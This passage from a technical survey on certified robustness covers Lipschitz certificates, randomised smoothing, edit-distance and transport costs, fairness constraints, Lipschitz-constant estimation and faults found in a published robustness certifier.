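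This rate cannot continue indefinitely. BRONet gained 7.7 points when its training set grew from 50,000 images to about four million, which is a little over six doublings. At five points per doubling, it would have risen from 70.6% to above 100%. Prach and Lampert saw the curve flatten on MNIST, where certified accuracy is already high. The gains also shrank when they added generated CIFAR-10 images without enlarging the network, perhaps in part because generated images are worse than real ones.

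The generated images also bring in outside information. According to Prach and Lampert, the makers of one such collection filtered it with a model trained on 940 million images. Collecting enough photographs to make a nearest-neighbour classifier robust is infeasible. Prach and Lampert estimate from the spacing of CIFAR-10 images that a collection would need at least 10³¹ images for a typical new image to have a neighbour at distance 1.

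### Comparing certificates with adversarial training

Brau and colleagues report that the best adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 keeps about 74% accuracy under attacks measured in the ℓ∞ norm. Its training used 300 million distinct generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. LipNeXt's 81.7% is for a different norm, so it does not show that certified training has overtaken adversarial training.

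The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 per colour value. Changing all 3,072 values by this much gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.74, twelve times the radius of LipNeXt's certificates. But a Euclidean adversary can change a single colour value by the full 36/255, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Neither percentage therefore implies anything definite about the other. The 74% is also only an upper bound, and the 81.7% is only a lower bound.

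Adversarial training also has limits. The same study fitted a trend to its results and projected that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many as the record network used.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one with a Lipschitz score by taking a majority vote over copies of the input with added Gaussian noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ and p(x) is the share of noisy copies of x that receive a given label, then the score Ψ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, where Ψ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

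A classifier on the number line shows where 1/σ comes from. If it answers "positive" for every number above zero, the share of positive votes at x is Ψ(x/σ), so the score is x/σ, which has slope 1/σ. No other classifier gives a steeper score. Moving the input by δ moves all its noisy copies by δ, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, this changes the share of votes most when the decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the move, as it is in this example.

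For the two leading classes, with shares p_A and p_B, the difference between the scores changes at a rate of at most 2/σ. Dividing the margin by this rate gives the certified radius:

(σ/2)·( Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B) ).

With σ = 0.25 and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the certified radius is 0.32. The certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the original classifier, which may still be fragile.

Nobody can compute the shares exactly for a deep network, so the program estimates them from a sample, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the true share is above 99.3%, which certifies a radius of 0.62 at σ = 0.25. If all of 100,000 copies receive the same label, the radius is 0.95, so a hundred times as much computation increases it by about half.

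Hu and colleagues consider smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, because even one false certificate in a thousand is too many there. For other uses, the computation is probably the greater obstacle. Smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of evaluations per image, so researchers have tested it mostly on samples of at most 1,000 images.

### Why standard attention is not Lipschitz

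Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are missing from these results because of their attention layers. An attention layer receives a sequence of tokens, each a list of numbers, and replaces every token by a weighted average over the sequence. The weights depend on products between tokens:

softmax( x·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·xᵀ / √d )·x·W_V,

where x holds the n tokens as rows, d is the number of entries per token, and W_Q, W_K and W_V are learned matrices. The input thus enters both the average and the weights.

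Three tokens with one entry each are enough to break the Lipschitz condition. Let the tokens be u, B and −B, and set all the learned matrices to 1. The new value of the first token is an average of u, B and −B with weights proportional to e^(u²), e^(uB) and e^(−uB). At u = 0 the weights are equal and the average is 0. A small increase in u shifts weight from −B to B, and the average rises at the rate (2B² + 1)/3. This rate is 1 for B = 1, 67 for B = 10 and 6,667 for B = 100, so no single constant bounds it for all inputs.

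If the tokens have a maximum size, as with images whose pixel values are bounded, the Lipschitz constant is finite. But in this example it grows with the square of that size, and the product of such bounds over dozens of layers would be too large to give a useful robustness certificate. Some researchers have therefore changed the attention mechanism. One variant computes the weights from squared distances between tokens instead of products, which makes it Lipschitz, but its bound worsens as the sequence gets longer. Another, LipsFormer, replaces every component of the transformer with a Lipschitz counterpart. This includes the normalisation layers, because the slope of the standard ones grows without limit as the entries of a token become more alike.

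Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they regard the Lipschitz variants as more useful for stabilising training. LipNeXt has the general layout of recent transformer-like image networks but uses shifts in place of attention. Smoothing can still provide a Euclidean certificate for a standard image-classifying transformer, since it needs only the classifier's predictions.

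## Training experiments with costs other than norms

The certified networks of the previous section measure changes to the input in the Euclidean norm. The certificate also works for other costs, and Brau and colleagues remark that its derivation requires neither an ℓp norm nor an image. Training is difficult because it requires layers whose Lipschitz constants are known for the new cost. Researchers have tried this for text, but for images and database records they have mostly trained classifiers against attacks measured by the new cost, which gives no guarantee.

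### Why norms do not fit text

The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality.

A norm compares inputs position by position, so both texts must have the same length, and an insertion shifts everything after it. Aligned from the first letter, "markets" and "smarkets" differ in all eight positions, although their edit distance is 1. Replacing each character with a vector of numbers does not help, because the vectors are still misaligned. Some certificates for language models avoid the problem by allowing only replacements. For example, *CluCERT* (2025) counts the words that differ between two sentences of equal length.

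### How LipsLev bounds a text classifier

*Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) introduced LipsLev, which trains text classifiers to be 1-Lipschitz with respect to the edit distance. The network turns each character into a learned vector, slides filters of width q along the text, applies ReLU, sums the results over all positions, and computes the class scores from these sums.

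Edit distance is defined only between texts, but the layers pass sequences of vectors to each other, so LipsLev uses an extended distance called ERP. To compute it, zero vectors are inserted anywhere in either sequence until both have the same length, and the norms of the differences at each position are added up. ERP is the smallest total that any choice of insertions gives. For example, the distance between (3, 5) and (3, 4, 5) is 4, obtained by inserting a zero between the 3 and the 5. If each character is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the norm is ℓ∞, ERP equals the edit distance. ERP is a general cost rather than a true distance, because adding a zero vector to a sequence gives a different sequence at distance 0 from the original.

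Each layer then gets a constant:

- For the character vectors it is M(E), the larger of two numbers: the greatest length of any vector (the cost of an insertion or deletion) and the greatest distance between two vectors (the cost of a replacement).
- For the filters it is M(K) = ‖K₁‖ + … + ‖K_q‖, where Kᵢ holds the weights for position i in the window. A character passes under each of these positions once as the window slides along.
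- ReLU and the summation have the constant 1.

For two classes with final weights w_y and w_z, the margin between them is meant to change per edit by at most

G = ‖w_y − w_z‖ᵣ · M(K) · M(E),

where the other norms are ℓp and 1/p + 1/r = 1. Dividing the margin by G and rounding down gives the number of edits the label should survive, and the certified radius is the smallest such number over all rival classes. During training, the network divides the output of each layer by the layer's constant, which makes every layer nominally 1-Lipschitz. Afterwards the weights can absorb these divisions, so they take no extra time in use.

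### A certificate for a short string

Suppose a spam filter reads one character at a time (q = 1). It represents "!" by (1, 0) and every letter by (0, 1), leaves these vectors unchanged, and subtracts the number of letters from the number of exclamation marks. A positive result means spam. For "Hi!!!!!", the margin is 5 − 2 = 3.

In the ℓ1 norm, the two vectors each have length 1 and are 2 apart, so M(E) is 2. The other constants are 1, and G is 2. The certified radius is 3/2 rounded down, which is 1. No larger radius is possible here, because replacing one exclamation mark with a letter leaves a margin of 1, but replacing two brings it to −1. Normalisation would halve the vectors, giving a margin of 1.5, a constant of 1 and the same radius.

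### An error in the bound for wider filters

The proof of the constant M(K) fails for filters wider than one character. The sequences (1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) have ERP distance 0, since inserting a zero adds nothing to the distance. A filter that adds neighbouring values turns them into (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1), whose distance is 2, so no finite constant works for this filter. The error in the proof is that it chooses the best alignment separately for each position in the filter and adds up the results, although all positions have to share one alignment.

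The error also affects the final bound on G. Suppose an alphabet has two characters with the values 1 and −1, a long text alternates between them, and a filter of width 10 has weights that alternate between −1 and 1. Every full window then gives 10 or −10, and ReLU keeps only the positive values. Deleting one character from the middle removes ten windows that contributed 50 to the sum and creates nine windows across the gap that contribute 8 + 4 + 2 + 6 = 20. The score therefore changes by 30, but G is only 10 · 2 = 20.

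Abad Rocamora and colleagues used filters of width 10 on three of their four data sets and width 5 on the fourth. At width 5, the same construction changes the score by 9, just inside the bound of 10. Trained filters need not resemble this one, and the published totals are all consistent with the certificates, but the theorem does not prove the certificates valid.

A weaker bound does hold for networks with one layer of filters, where one edit changes the margin by at most (q + 1)/2 times G. The proof pairs the windows before an insertion with those after it, starting from whichever end gives the smaller total. For q = 10 the factor is 5.5, so a text with a printed radius of 6 is certainly safe against one edit.

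The paper also makes a smaller error that matters to anyone extending the method. It states that applying any Lipschitz function to every vector preserves the bound, but the function must also map zero to zero, as ReLU does. For example, the constant function 1 has a Lipschitz constant of 0, but adding a character to the input adds an extra 1 to the output. The network therefore cannot use the additive constants that most layers include.

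### Results on news and reviews

The experiments covered news articles sorted by topic (AG-News), sentences from film reviews (SST-2), whole film reviews (IMDB) and real and fake news (Fake-News). Each network had one layer of filters. For each data set, the table shows the version with the highest accuracy that LipsLev verified at one edit. Figures are percentages of the test texts, which numbered 1,000 for most data sets and 50 for Fake-News.

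| Data set | Clean accuracy | Exhaustive check, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | Attacked accuracy, 2 edits | LipsLev, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 46.5 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 26.1 | 1.8 |
| IMDB | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 59.8 | 5.9 |
| Fake-News | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 79.3 | 75.3 |

The exhaustive check runs the network on every text within one edit of the input, up to 85,686 variants for a single AG-News article. Its result is exact and doesn't depend on the faulty theorem.

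On AG-News, the network labels 74.8% of articles correctly, and 62.1% keep their correct label under any single-character edit. LipsLev verified 38.80% at distance 1, so most of the gap between accuracy and verified accuracy at one edit comes from the looseness of the bound rather than from fragile labels. At distance 2, LipsLev verified 13.93%, while 46.5% survived the attack. The 32.6% that survived but were not verified may or may not be robust to two edits.

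Results on Fake-News look much better, partly because longer texts are easier to verify. In a larger run on 1,000 texts, LipsLev verified 88.9% at one edit, 15.8% at six and 4.3% at ten. With the corrected bound, the 15.8% figure for six edits becomes a sound guarantee against one edit.

The advantage of LipsLev is speed, as it took about 0.01 seconds for an AG-News article, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reported a speedup of four to seven orders of magnitude, but their timings show it was between about 900 and 165,000 times faster, or three to five orders. They also tested interval bound propagation, an older method that tracks the range of values each unit can take. It verified 61.5% of IMDB reviews, compared with 31.4% for LipsLev, but took slightly longer than the exhaustive check, so there was no reason to use it.

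The constraint lowered the same architecture's accuracy on held-out SST-2 sentences from between 86% and 89% to between 63% and 67%. A classifier that always gives the more common answer scores 55.7%. Since no edit changes its answer, its certified accuracy is also 55.7% at any distance, far above anything LipsLev achieved on these sentences. One network that Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained with a strong penalty on G ended up at almost exactly 55.7%. Certified accuracy for a new cost is therefore hard to interpret without the clean accuracy.

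Adding more layers lowered both kinds of accuracy. Modern language models raise further problems. They group characters into tokens, so one typing error can change several tokens, and their attention layers have no Lipschitz constant.

### Deleting characters at random

Randomised smoothing can also produce a score that is Lipschitz for the edit distance. The smoothed classifier deletes each character in the copies with probability p before the vote, instead of adding Gaussian noise. An edit has no effect on a copy that has lost the edited character. Huang and colleagues showed that r edits can therefore change a class's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ, as reported in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026). This is never more than r(1 − p), so the share is (1 − p)-Lipschitz for the edit distance.

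With p = 0.9, five edits can change the share by 0.41 and six by 0.47. With two classes, a share of 95% therefore certifies five edits. However, the classifier sees only about a tenth of the text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that smoothing certified less of AG-News than LipsLev did at one edit (4.6% against 38.8%), but more of SST-2 in the matching setting (22.4% against 14.6%). They applied smoothing to networks already trained for LipsLev, so a network trained on shortened texts might do better.

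Smoothing has also been used with an asymmetric cost. *AdaptDel* (2025) lets the designer choose which edits the adversary may use, and notes that the distance is asymmetric if it includes deletions without insertions, or the reverse. If only deletions are allowed, turning "unfair" into "fair" costs 2 and the opposite change is impossible. The certificates still hold, partly because forbidding some edits can never lower the cost of a change, so any guarantee for the full edit distance still applies.

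### Perceptual distances between images

Two photographs can look alike and still be far apart in every ℓp norm. Perceptual distances are designed to measure how different two images look to people. DreamSim, a widely used one, passes both images through large networks and compares the resulting feature vectors by 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between them.

*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) showed how easily an attack distorts such a distance. It tested this on image triplets in which people had judged which of two variants looks more like a reference image. The distance DreamSim agreed with people on 96.2% of the triplets. An attack that changed the reference image by 0.5 in ℓ2, too little for people to see, reduced agreement to 46.3%, and a change of 2 reduced it to 0.9%.

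They then trained a 1-Lipschitz network to imitate DreamSim's features. If f is 1-Lipschitz and its outputs all have length 1, a perturbation δ of one image changes the distance by at most ‖δ‖₂. For a reference x and variants x₀ and x₁, the preference between the variants is certain up to a radius of

(difference between the two distances) / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂.

This new distance, LipSim, agreed with people on 85.6% of the triplets, and on 72.2% after an attack of size 2. The version with the same clean score had certified scores of 62.9% at radius 36/255 and 11.2% at radius 108/255 (about 0.42). Under an attack of size 0.5, which is larger than either radius, agreement was still 82.9%, more than seventy points above the certified score at 108/255. Training for larger margins raised the certified scores to 66.4% and 23.5% but lowered the clean score to 82.9%.

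In this experiment, the Lipschitz constraint uses the Euclidean norm and makes the perceptual cost itself stable. No classifier in the study was trained to be Lipschitz with respect to a perceptual cost. Doing so directly with LipSim's formula would fail, because 1 − cos θ equals half the squared distance between unit vectors, and only constant scores are Lipschitz with respect to a squared distance on a connected domain. A designer would have to use the plain distance ‖f(x) − f(y)‖₂ instead. This is simple to arrange, since any 1-Lipschitz function of the features satisfies the condition.

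### Moving pixel mass

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, measured changes to an image by transport cost. They scaled each image so that its pixel values add up to 1 and treated the values as mass. The cost of turning one image into another is the smallest possible total of mass times distance moved. Transport here is between two images, whereas in the hardness theorem it is between two populations.

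Shifting a sharp black-and-white pattern sideways by one pixel makes the largest possible change in ℓ∞, because some pixels switch between black and white, but it moves each bit of mass by only one pixel. Making the whole pattern greyer changes no single pixel much, but it requires moving mass across the image.

A transport attack with a budget of 0.1 cut the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 94.7% to 3%. That budget is enough to move a tenth of an image's mass by one pixel. The accuracy of a network with certified training against ℓ∞ perturbations fell only from 66% to 61%. A network adversarially trained with transport attacks had 80.7% accuracy on clean images and 76% under attack.

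The 76% may be too optimistic. Wong and colleagues used a fast approximate method to keep each step of the attack within the distance limit. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) tested this method on random vectors, found that its results always stayed well below the limit, and calls the attack substantially suboptimal. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) supports the use of transport distance, though not the original figures. It reports that transport distance grew roughly in proportion to the size of common real-world changes to images, while ℓ2 distance did not.

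None of this training made a classifier Lipschitz for the transport cost. Wong and colleagues write that existing certified defences do not extend easily to it. A Euclidean certificate does imply one for transport, because moving a mass m by one pixel changes the scaled image by at most √2·m in ℓ2. But scaling divides the image by its total mass, which is about 1,536 for a CIFAR-10 image of medium brightness. The usual radius of 36/255 therefore shrinks to a transport radius of about 0.000065, some 1,500 times smaller than the budget in the experiment.

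### Prices for changing a record

In fraud detection, whether a change is visible hardly matters. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, ask whether raising a transaction from $200 to $201 is imperceptible, or switching from an Android phone to an iPhone, and conclude that the question is the wrong one. What limits a fraudster is money. They set a price for changing each feature and add up the prices. For a numerical feature j, moving from x to x′ costs

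c⁻·max(0, x − x′) + c⁺·max(0, x′ − x),

with separate rates for decreases and increases. For a feature the adversary cannot touch, the price is in effect infinite.

Their three data sets contained about 3,400 Twitter accounts (some of them bots), 600,000 card transactions and 300,000 home loan applications. For the Twitter data, they assumed that an adversary can buy older accounts, likes and retweets on illegal markets. For the loan data, they let the adversary alter 28 of the 33 features.

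An exact attack searches through combinations of feature changes and needs thousands of model evaluations, which is too slow for training. Kireev and colleagues therefore let the training adversary use in-between values, such as half Android and half iPhone, at costs no higher than those of the real changes. Training can then use gradient steps, and its adversary can do at least as much as a real one.

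They also modelled an adversary who seeks profit. A fraudulent payment of $2,000 justifies more spending than one of $200, so this adversary's budget should depend on the gain. They report that defences that assume the same budget for every example can make a classifier weaker against a profit-seeking adversary, while defences that vary the budget with the gain do well against both profit-seeking and fixed-budget adversaries.

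This is adversarial training, again without a guarantee. A Lipschitz score for the same prices would give a certified radius in dollars, and the shop could compare it directly with the fraudster's possible gain. For linear scores the constraint is easy to write down. With constant rates, the score w·x is K-Lipschitz for the summed cost exactly when every weight satisfies

−K·c⁺ ≤ w ≤ K·c⁻,

using the rates for that feature. If nobody can lower a feature, c⁻ is infinite and the upper limit disappears. Training a logistic regression under these limits would take one extra line of code. Yet none of the experiments in this section trained a classifier to be Lipschitz for an asymmetric cost or for one with infinite values, and the claim that such costs make better classifiers has no training evidence here. LipsLev, the one direct attempt at a cost other than a norm, uses a symmetric and finite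 distance between texts.

### Similarity between people

The same inequality has a second use, in fairness. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) that a decision procedure should treat similar people similarly. Let d(x, y) measure how different two people are for the task at hand, and let M(x) be the probabilities of the possible decisions about x. They require

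D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y,

where D is a distance between probability distributions. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and D is the total variation distance, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points. A fixed threshold breaks this rule for applicants just above and just below it, so the procedure has to decide borderline cases partly at random. The best procedure under the constraint is the solution of a linear program.

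If two groups of people are close in transport cost under d, every procedure that satisfies the condition approves them at nearly the same average rate. Cranko and colleagues used the same argument to prove that strong adversaries defeat Lipschitz classifiers. Similar averages are a loss of information in their setting but the aim here, provided that the two groups ought to receive similar treatment.

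Whether the classifier is fair depends on the similarity metric d, and Dwork and colleagues treat finding it as one of the hardest parts of their framework. They suggest that it might come from a regulator or from public debate. A bank that measures similarity by postcode and income can satisfy the Lipschitz inequality and still reproduce any injustice reflected in those two measures.

### Choosing the cost

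A guarantee stated in terms of a cost is only as accurate as that cost. Suppose the online shop's designer believes that each year of account age costs a fraudster $10, and certifies a score against changes costing up to $20, which covers two years of age. If old accounts sell for $2 per year of age, the fraudster can go beyond the certified range for about $4.

Underestimating the adversary's costs does not break the guarantee. If the assumed cost never exceeds the real one, then h(x) − h(y) ≤ K·c(x, y) still holds after replacing c by the real cost. Kireev and colleagues likewise note that their defences need only a lower bound on the adversary's costs. But lower assumed costs shrink the separation between the classes and force the scores closer together, and at zero cost the score must be constant. The designer therefore has to know the real costs well enough to choose a lower bound that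 is both safe and useful.

Defenders of general costs can answer that a norm is also a choice. Kireev and colleagues point out that anyone who uses an ℓp distance must still decide how large a perturbation to allow, which takes knowledge of the application. A norm can also assign a large cost to a harmless change, as the one-pixel shift shows. I see no reason in these experiments to regard ℓ2 as neutral.

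Norms are imperfect, but other costs have faults too. Under edit distance, changing one character turns "the film is not good" into "the film is now good", so a classifier with a certified radius of 1 on the first sentence must give both the same label. Replacing "film" with "movie" takes five edits, although it preserves the meaning. With norms, groups can also compare their results, because they fix the norm and radius in advance, whereas a designer who invents a cost can choose one that makes the classifier look robust.

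A cost learned from human judgements is computed by a network, which small perturbations can also fool. When Ghazanfari and colleagues perturbed photographs by 1 in ℓ2, the average DreamSim distance between the originals and the altered copies rose to about 0.6, a value typical of visibly different pictures. A score that is K-Lipschitz for DreamSim could therefore change by about 0.6·K under a perturbation nobody can see. A learned cost protects a classifier only if the cost itself is stable, and Ghazanfari and colleagues used a Lipschitz constraint in the Euclidean norm to stabilise it.

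## Measured slopes of trained networks and audits of certificates

A certificate depends on the Lipschitz constant as much as on the cost. If a program divides the margin by too small a constant, the certified radius is too large. This error can't be found by checking the theorem behind the certificate, since the constant is one of its assumptions, or by reading a benchmark table, which only lists the program's output. Researchers have therefore measured the slopes of trained networks and tested the programs that issue certificates. They have mostly used the Euclidean norm, so distances below are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

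### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

The score of a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Within each piece, the same hidden units are active (their inputs are positive), so the gradient is constant. The Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest of these gradients. A network with 100 hidden units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of active units.

This problem is hard because it contains a well-known hard problem; a large number of combinations alone would not make it hard. The known problem is to divide the towns on a map into two groups so that as many roads as possible run between the groups. The corresponding network has one input coordinate for each road and one hidden unit for each town. Each road's coordinate has weight 1 in the unit for the town at one end, weight −1 in the unit for the town at the other end, and weight 0 in every other unit. The score is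 the sum of the units' ReLU outputs.

The gradient is the sum of the active units' weights. A road contributes 1 or −1 if exactly one of its ends is active. Otherwise it contributes nothing, because either both ends are active and their weights cancel, or neither is active. The squared length of the gradient is therefore the number of roads between active and inactive towns. If the roads connect all the towns, every division of the towns into two non-empty groups occurs for some input, so the squared Lipschitz constant is the largest possible number of roads between two groups. Finding that number is NP-hard, so finding the Lipschitz constant is too, as Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018.

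### Bounds from above and below

For three towns joined by three roads, at most two roads can run between the groups, so the network's constant is √2 (about 1.41). The product of the layer bounds is 3. LipSDP, a method from 2019, gives a tighter upper bound by handling all layers together in one large convex optimisation problem, but its computing time rises steeply with depth. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) splits this problem into small ones solved layer by layer.

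A local Lipschitz bound holds only within a ball around one input. In a small ball, many units are always active or always inactive, so the network is closer to linear. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has a product bound of 2. Between x = 2 and x = 4, the first unit is always active and the second never is, so the network outputs x and its local constant is 1. Because a local constant applies only inside its ball, the certified radius is the smaller of the ball's radius and the margin divided by the constant.

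An upper bound that is too high is still valid, but it makes the certificate weaker than necessary. Luo and colleagues found that earlier papers had given the Lipschitz constant of the sigmoid activation, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, as 1 instead of the correct ¼. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, this mistake makes the product of the layers' constants about a million times too large.

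Lower bounds are easier to obtain: compute the gradient at many inputs and take the largest norm. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, did this on training data and compared the result with the product bound. For a problem with two input coordinates and three classes, the lower bound was 135.8 and the product bound was 389.1. Gradients at a million points spread over the input square gave 144.2, so the lower bound from the training data was close to the steepest slope.

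For ResNet50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, the two bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. The product was already about 10²⁷ before training. Khromov and Singh used a sample of 200,000 images for the lower bound, because using all 1.2 million at a single stage of training would have taken almost as much computation as training the network.

Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, explain part of this gap. They study very wide networks with random weights, as before training, and no additive constants. For a network with L hidden layers, they prove that the true constant grows only like √(1 + ln L), which is 1 for one layer and 2.2 for fifty. The largest singular value of each square layer is about 2.8, so the product over fifty such layers is about 4 × 10²². In the Euclidean norm,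 the true constant is at most a fixed multiple of √(1 + ln L) times the size of the gradient at a single input.

That theorem does not cover trained networks, and training makes networks steeper. In one small network, Khromov and Singh's lower bound grew 63-fold during training. They therefore looked for steeper points that their samples might have missed. They took the 1,000 ImageNet images at which ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, had the largest gradients, and blended them into a million mixtures. Gradients tended to be larger at the mixtures, but by less than a factor of two. Adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 images also raised the lower bound only slightly.

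Khromov and Singh conclude that the lower bound reflects the steepest slope on and near the data much better than the product does. This is convincing as a description of typical networks, but a single steep place that the sample missed can make a certificate false. CLEVER has the same problem. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes how it samples gradients at random in a ball and uses the statistics of extreme values to extrapolate to the steepest slope. If no sample hits a narrow steep region, the extrapolation is likely to miss it too.

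### One photograph and two networks

An upper bound for one network and a lower bound for another can sometimes show which is more robust. Brau and colleagues, for example, compared ResNet-56 with a 1-Lipschitz network on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. ResNet-56 lost its margin of 10.2 within a distance of about 0.07, while the 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of √2 · 0.24, or about 0.34. ResNet-56 had thirty times the margin, but the distance to its decision boundary was less than a third of the other network's certified radius.

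The margin of ResNet-56 must fall at an average rate of about 146 to lose 10.2 within a distance of 0.07, while the margin of the 1-Lipschitz network can fall at a rate of at most √2. Changing about 320 of the photograph's 3,072 colour values by one brightness level each gives a distance of 0.07. Changing all 3,072 by one level gives a distance of 0.22, and the 1-Lipschitz network's certificate guarantees that even this change does not alter its label.

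The ranking is certain for this photograph because 0.07 is an upper limit on one distance and 0.24 is a lower limit on the other. But this is only one photograph, which Brau and colleagues chose as an illustration.

### Whether slope predicts attacked accuracy

Networks with gentler slopes tend to resist attacks better. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two fully connected networks that both classify about 45% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their Lipschitz bounds are 15.2 and 7,618.8, in a norm that averages over coordinates. As the attack budget grew, the network with the lower bound lost accuracy more slowly. The networks also differed in their optimiser and in how training restrained their weights, so the bound may not be the only reason.

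Slope alone cannot cause robustness, because rescaling the scores changes the slope without moving the decision boundary. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin, an arbitrarily small loss and an arbitrarily large local Lipschitz constant at the same input, and concludes that confidence does not imply stability. But the scores 1000x and −1000x have a large margin, a small loss and a large local constant at x = 1, which is one unit from the boundary.

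The ratio of margin to slope is a better guide, which fits the measurements of Yang and colleagues.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) comes closer to separating cause from correlation because it combines the same kind of Lipschitz training with different final layers. With the usual softmax layer, Lipschitz training had almost no benefit beyond MNIST. The paper also used a prototype layer, which assigns an input to the class of the nearest learned example. On MNIST, Lipschitz training increased the average change needed to flip this network's label from 1.57 to 2.93. On CIFAR-10 and a small set of ImageNet photographs, flipping the label took clearly larger changes for the prototype networks than for all the networks with linear final layers, with or without Lipschitz training, so the final layer mattered more than Lipschitz training on those images. The training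 only encouraged small slopes near sampled inputs, so these results do not show what a strict bound would achieve.

The correlation between slope and attacked accuracy may also have a cause unrelated to robustness. Many measurements of slope follow the network's gradient, and so do most attacks. If the gradient is a poor guide, both searches fail, and the network looks both smooth and robust. Upper bounds avoid this problem. Xu and Sivaranjani computed local upper bounds for one ordinary and one robustly trained MNIST network and report that the bounds agree closely with the networks' robustness, but two networks are too few to establish a pattern.

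Reducing the Lipschitz constant at a fixed margin increases the guaranteed radius, so the certificate supports a causal claim. Measured slopes across different networks cannot test this claim because training seldom keeps the margin fixed.

### Faults in a certifier

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the program that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson had published with their "globally robust" networks. The program estimates a Lipschitz constant for the difference between each pair of class scores. It is meant to certify an image if the winning score exceeds every other by more than the constant times the radius. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks a proof that the code meets its specification for every input. They found three faults in the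 original program:

- A safeguard against division by zero led it to underestimate the constants of layers with very small weights.
- It certified any image whose class scores were all equal, at every radius, although such an image lies on the decision boundary.
- Rounding turned some very small constants into zero.

To demonstrate the first fault, they took an MNIST network trained without any robustness method and prepared its weights to trigger the error. The network's accuracy was 98.45%, and the program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. A change of that length is equivalent to switching between two and three pixels from black to white. Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples within the radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the program had certified. The network's true robust accuracy was therefore at most 13.2%. (Brau and colleagues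 write that the share of adversarial examples exceeded the certified share, but 86.8% is less than 98.42%.)

The theorem behind the certificate was correct, but the constant was wrong, and the 98.42% would have appeared in a benchmark table as a genuine result. Attacking certified images can expose such an error because one successful attack refutes a certificate, though a certificate may still be false if the attack fails.

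Computed constants can also be too low without any programming error. The original program uses the power method, which finds the largest singular value of a matrix M by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by MᵀM. This turns the vector towards the direction that M stretches most. Stopping early gives an underestimate, because M stretches the vector by less than the maximum until it reaches that direction.

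Gram iteration approaches the largest singular value from above. It starts from the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M, which is never less than that value. Each step multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, which squares all the singular values and makes the largest one dominate. Taking the matching root at the end undoes the squaring. The table shows both methods for a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so the correct value is 2. The power method starts from the vector (1, 1).

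| Steps | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

The replacement program uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, so its arithmetic cannot round a constant down. On networks that Tobler and colleagues trained with Leino's method and did not tamper with, it gave certified accuracies of 95.40% on MNIST at radius 0.3, 79.54% on Fashion-MNIST at 0.25 and 35.95% on CIFAR-10 at 0.141. The original program's figures were higher by only 0.01, 0.03 and 0.22 percentage points. The faults therefore give little reason to doubt results for honestly trained networks, but they matter to somebody who downloads a network from a stranger and relies on the certifier to check it.

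The looseness of a global constant can vary greatly, even among these same networks. On MNIST, the certified share of images was 1.7 points below the share that survived several attacks. On CIFAR-10, the certifier proved 46.1% of the predictions stable and attacks changed at least 33.4%, leaving about a fifth unresolved.

### Rounding inside the network

The verified program still assumes that the network computes with exact numbers. Real networks round the result of almost every operation, and a rounded score is not Lipschitz. If a program rounds scores to the nearest hundredth, two inputs can be as close as we like and still have scores that differ by 0.01. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) asked whether Lipschitz bounds are loose enough to cover these rounding errors.

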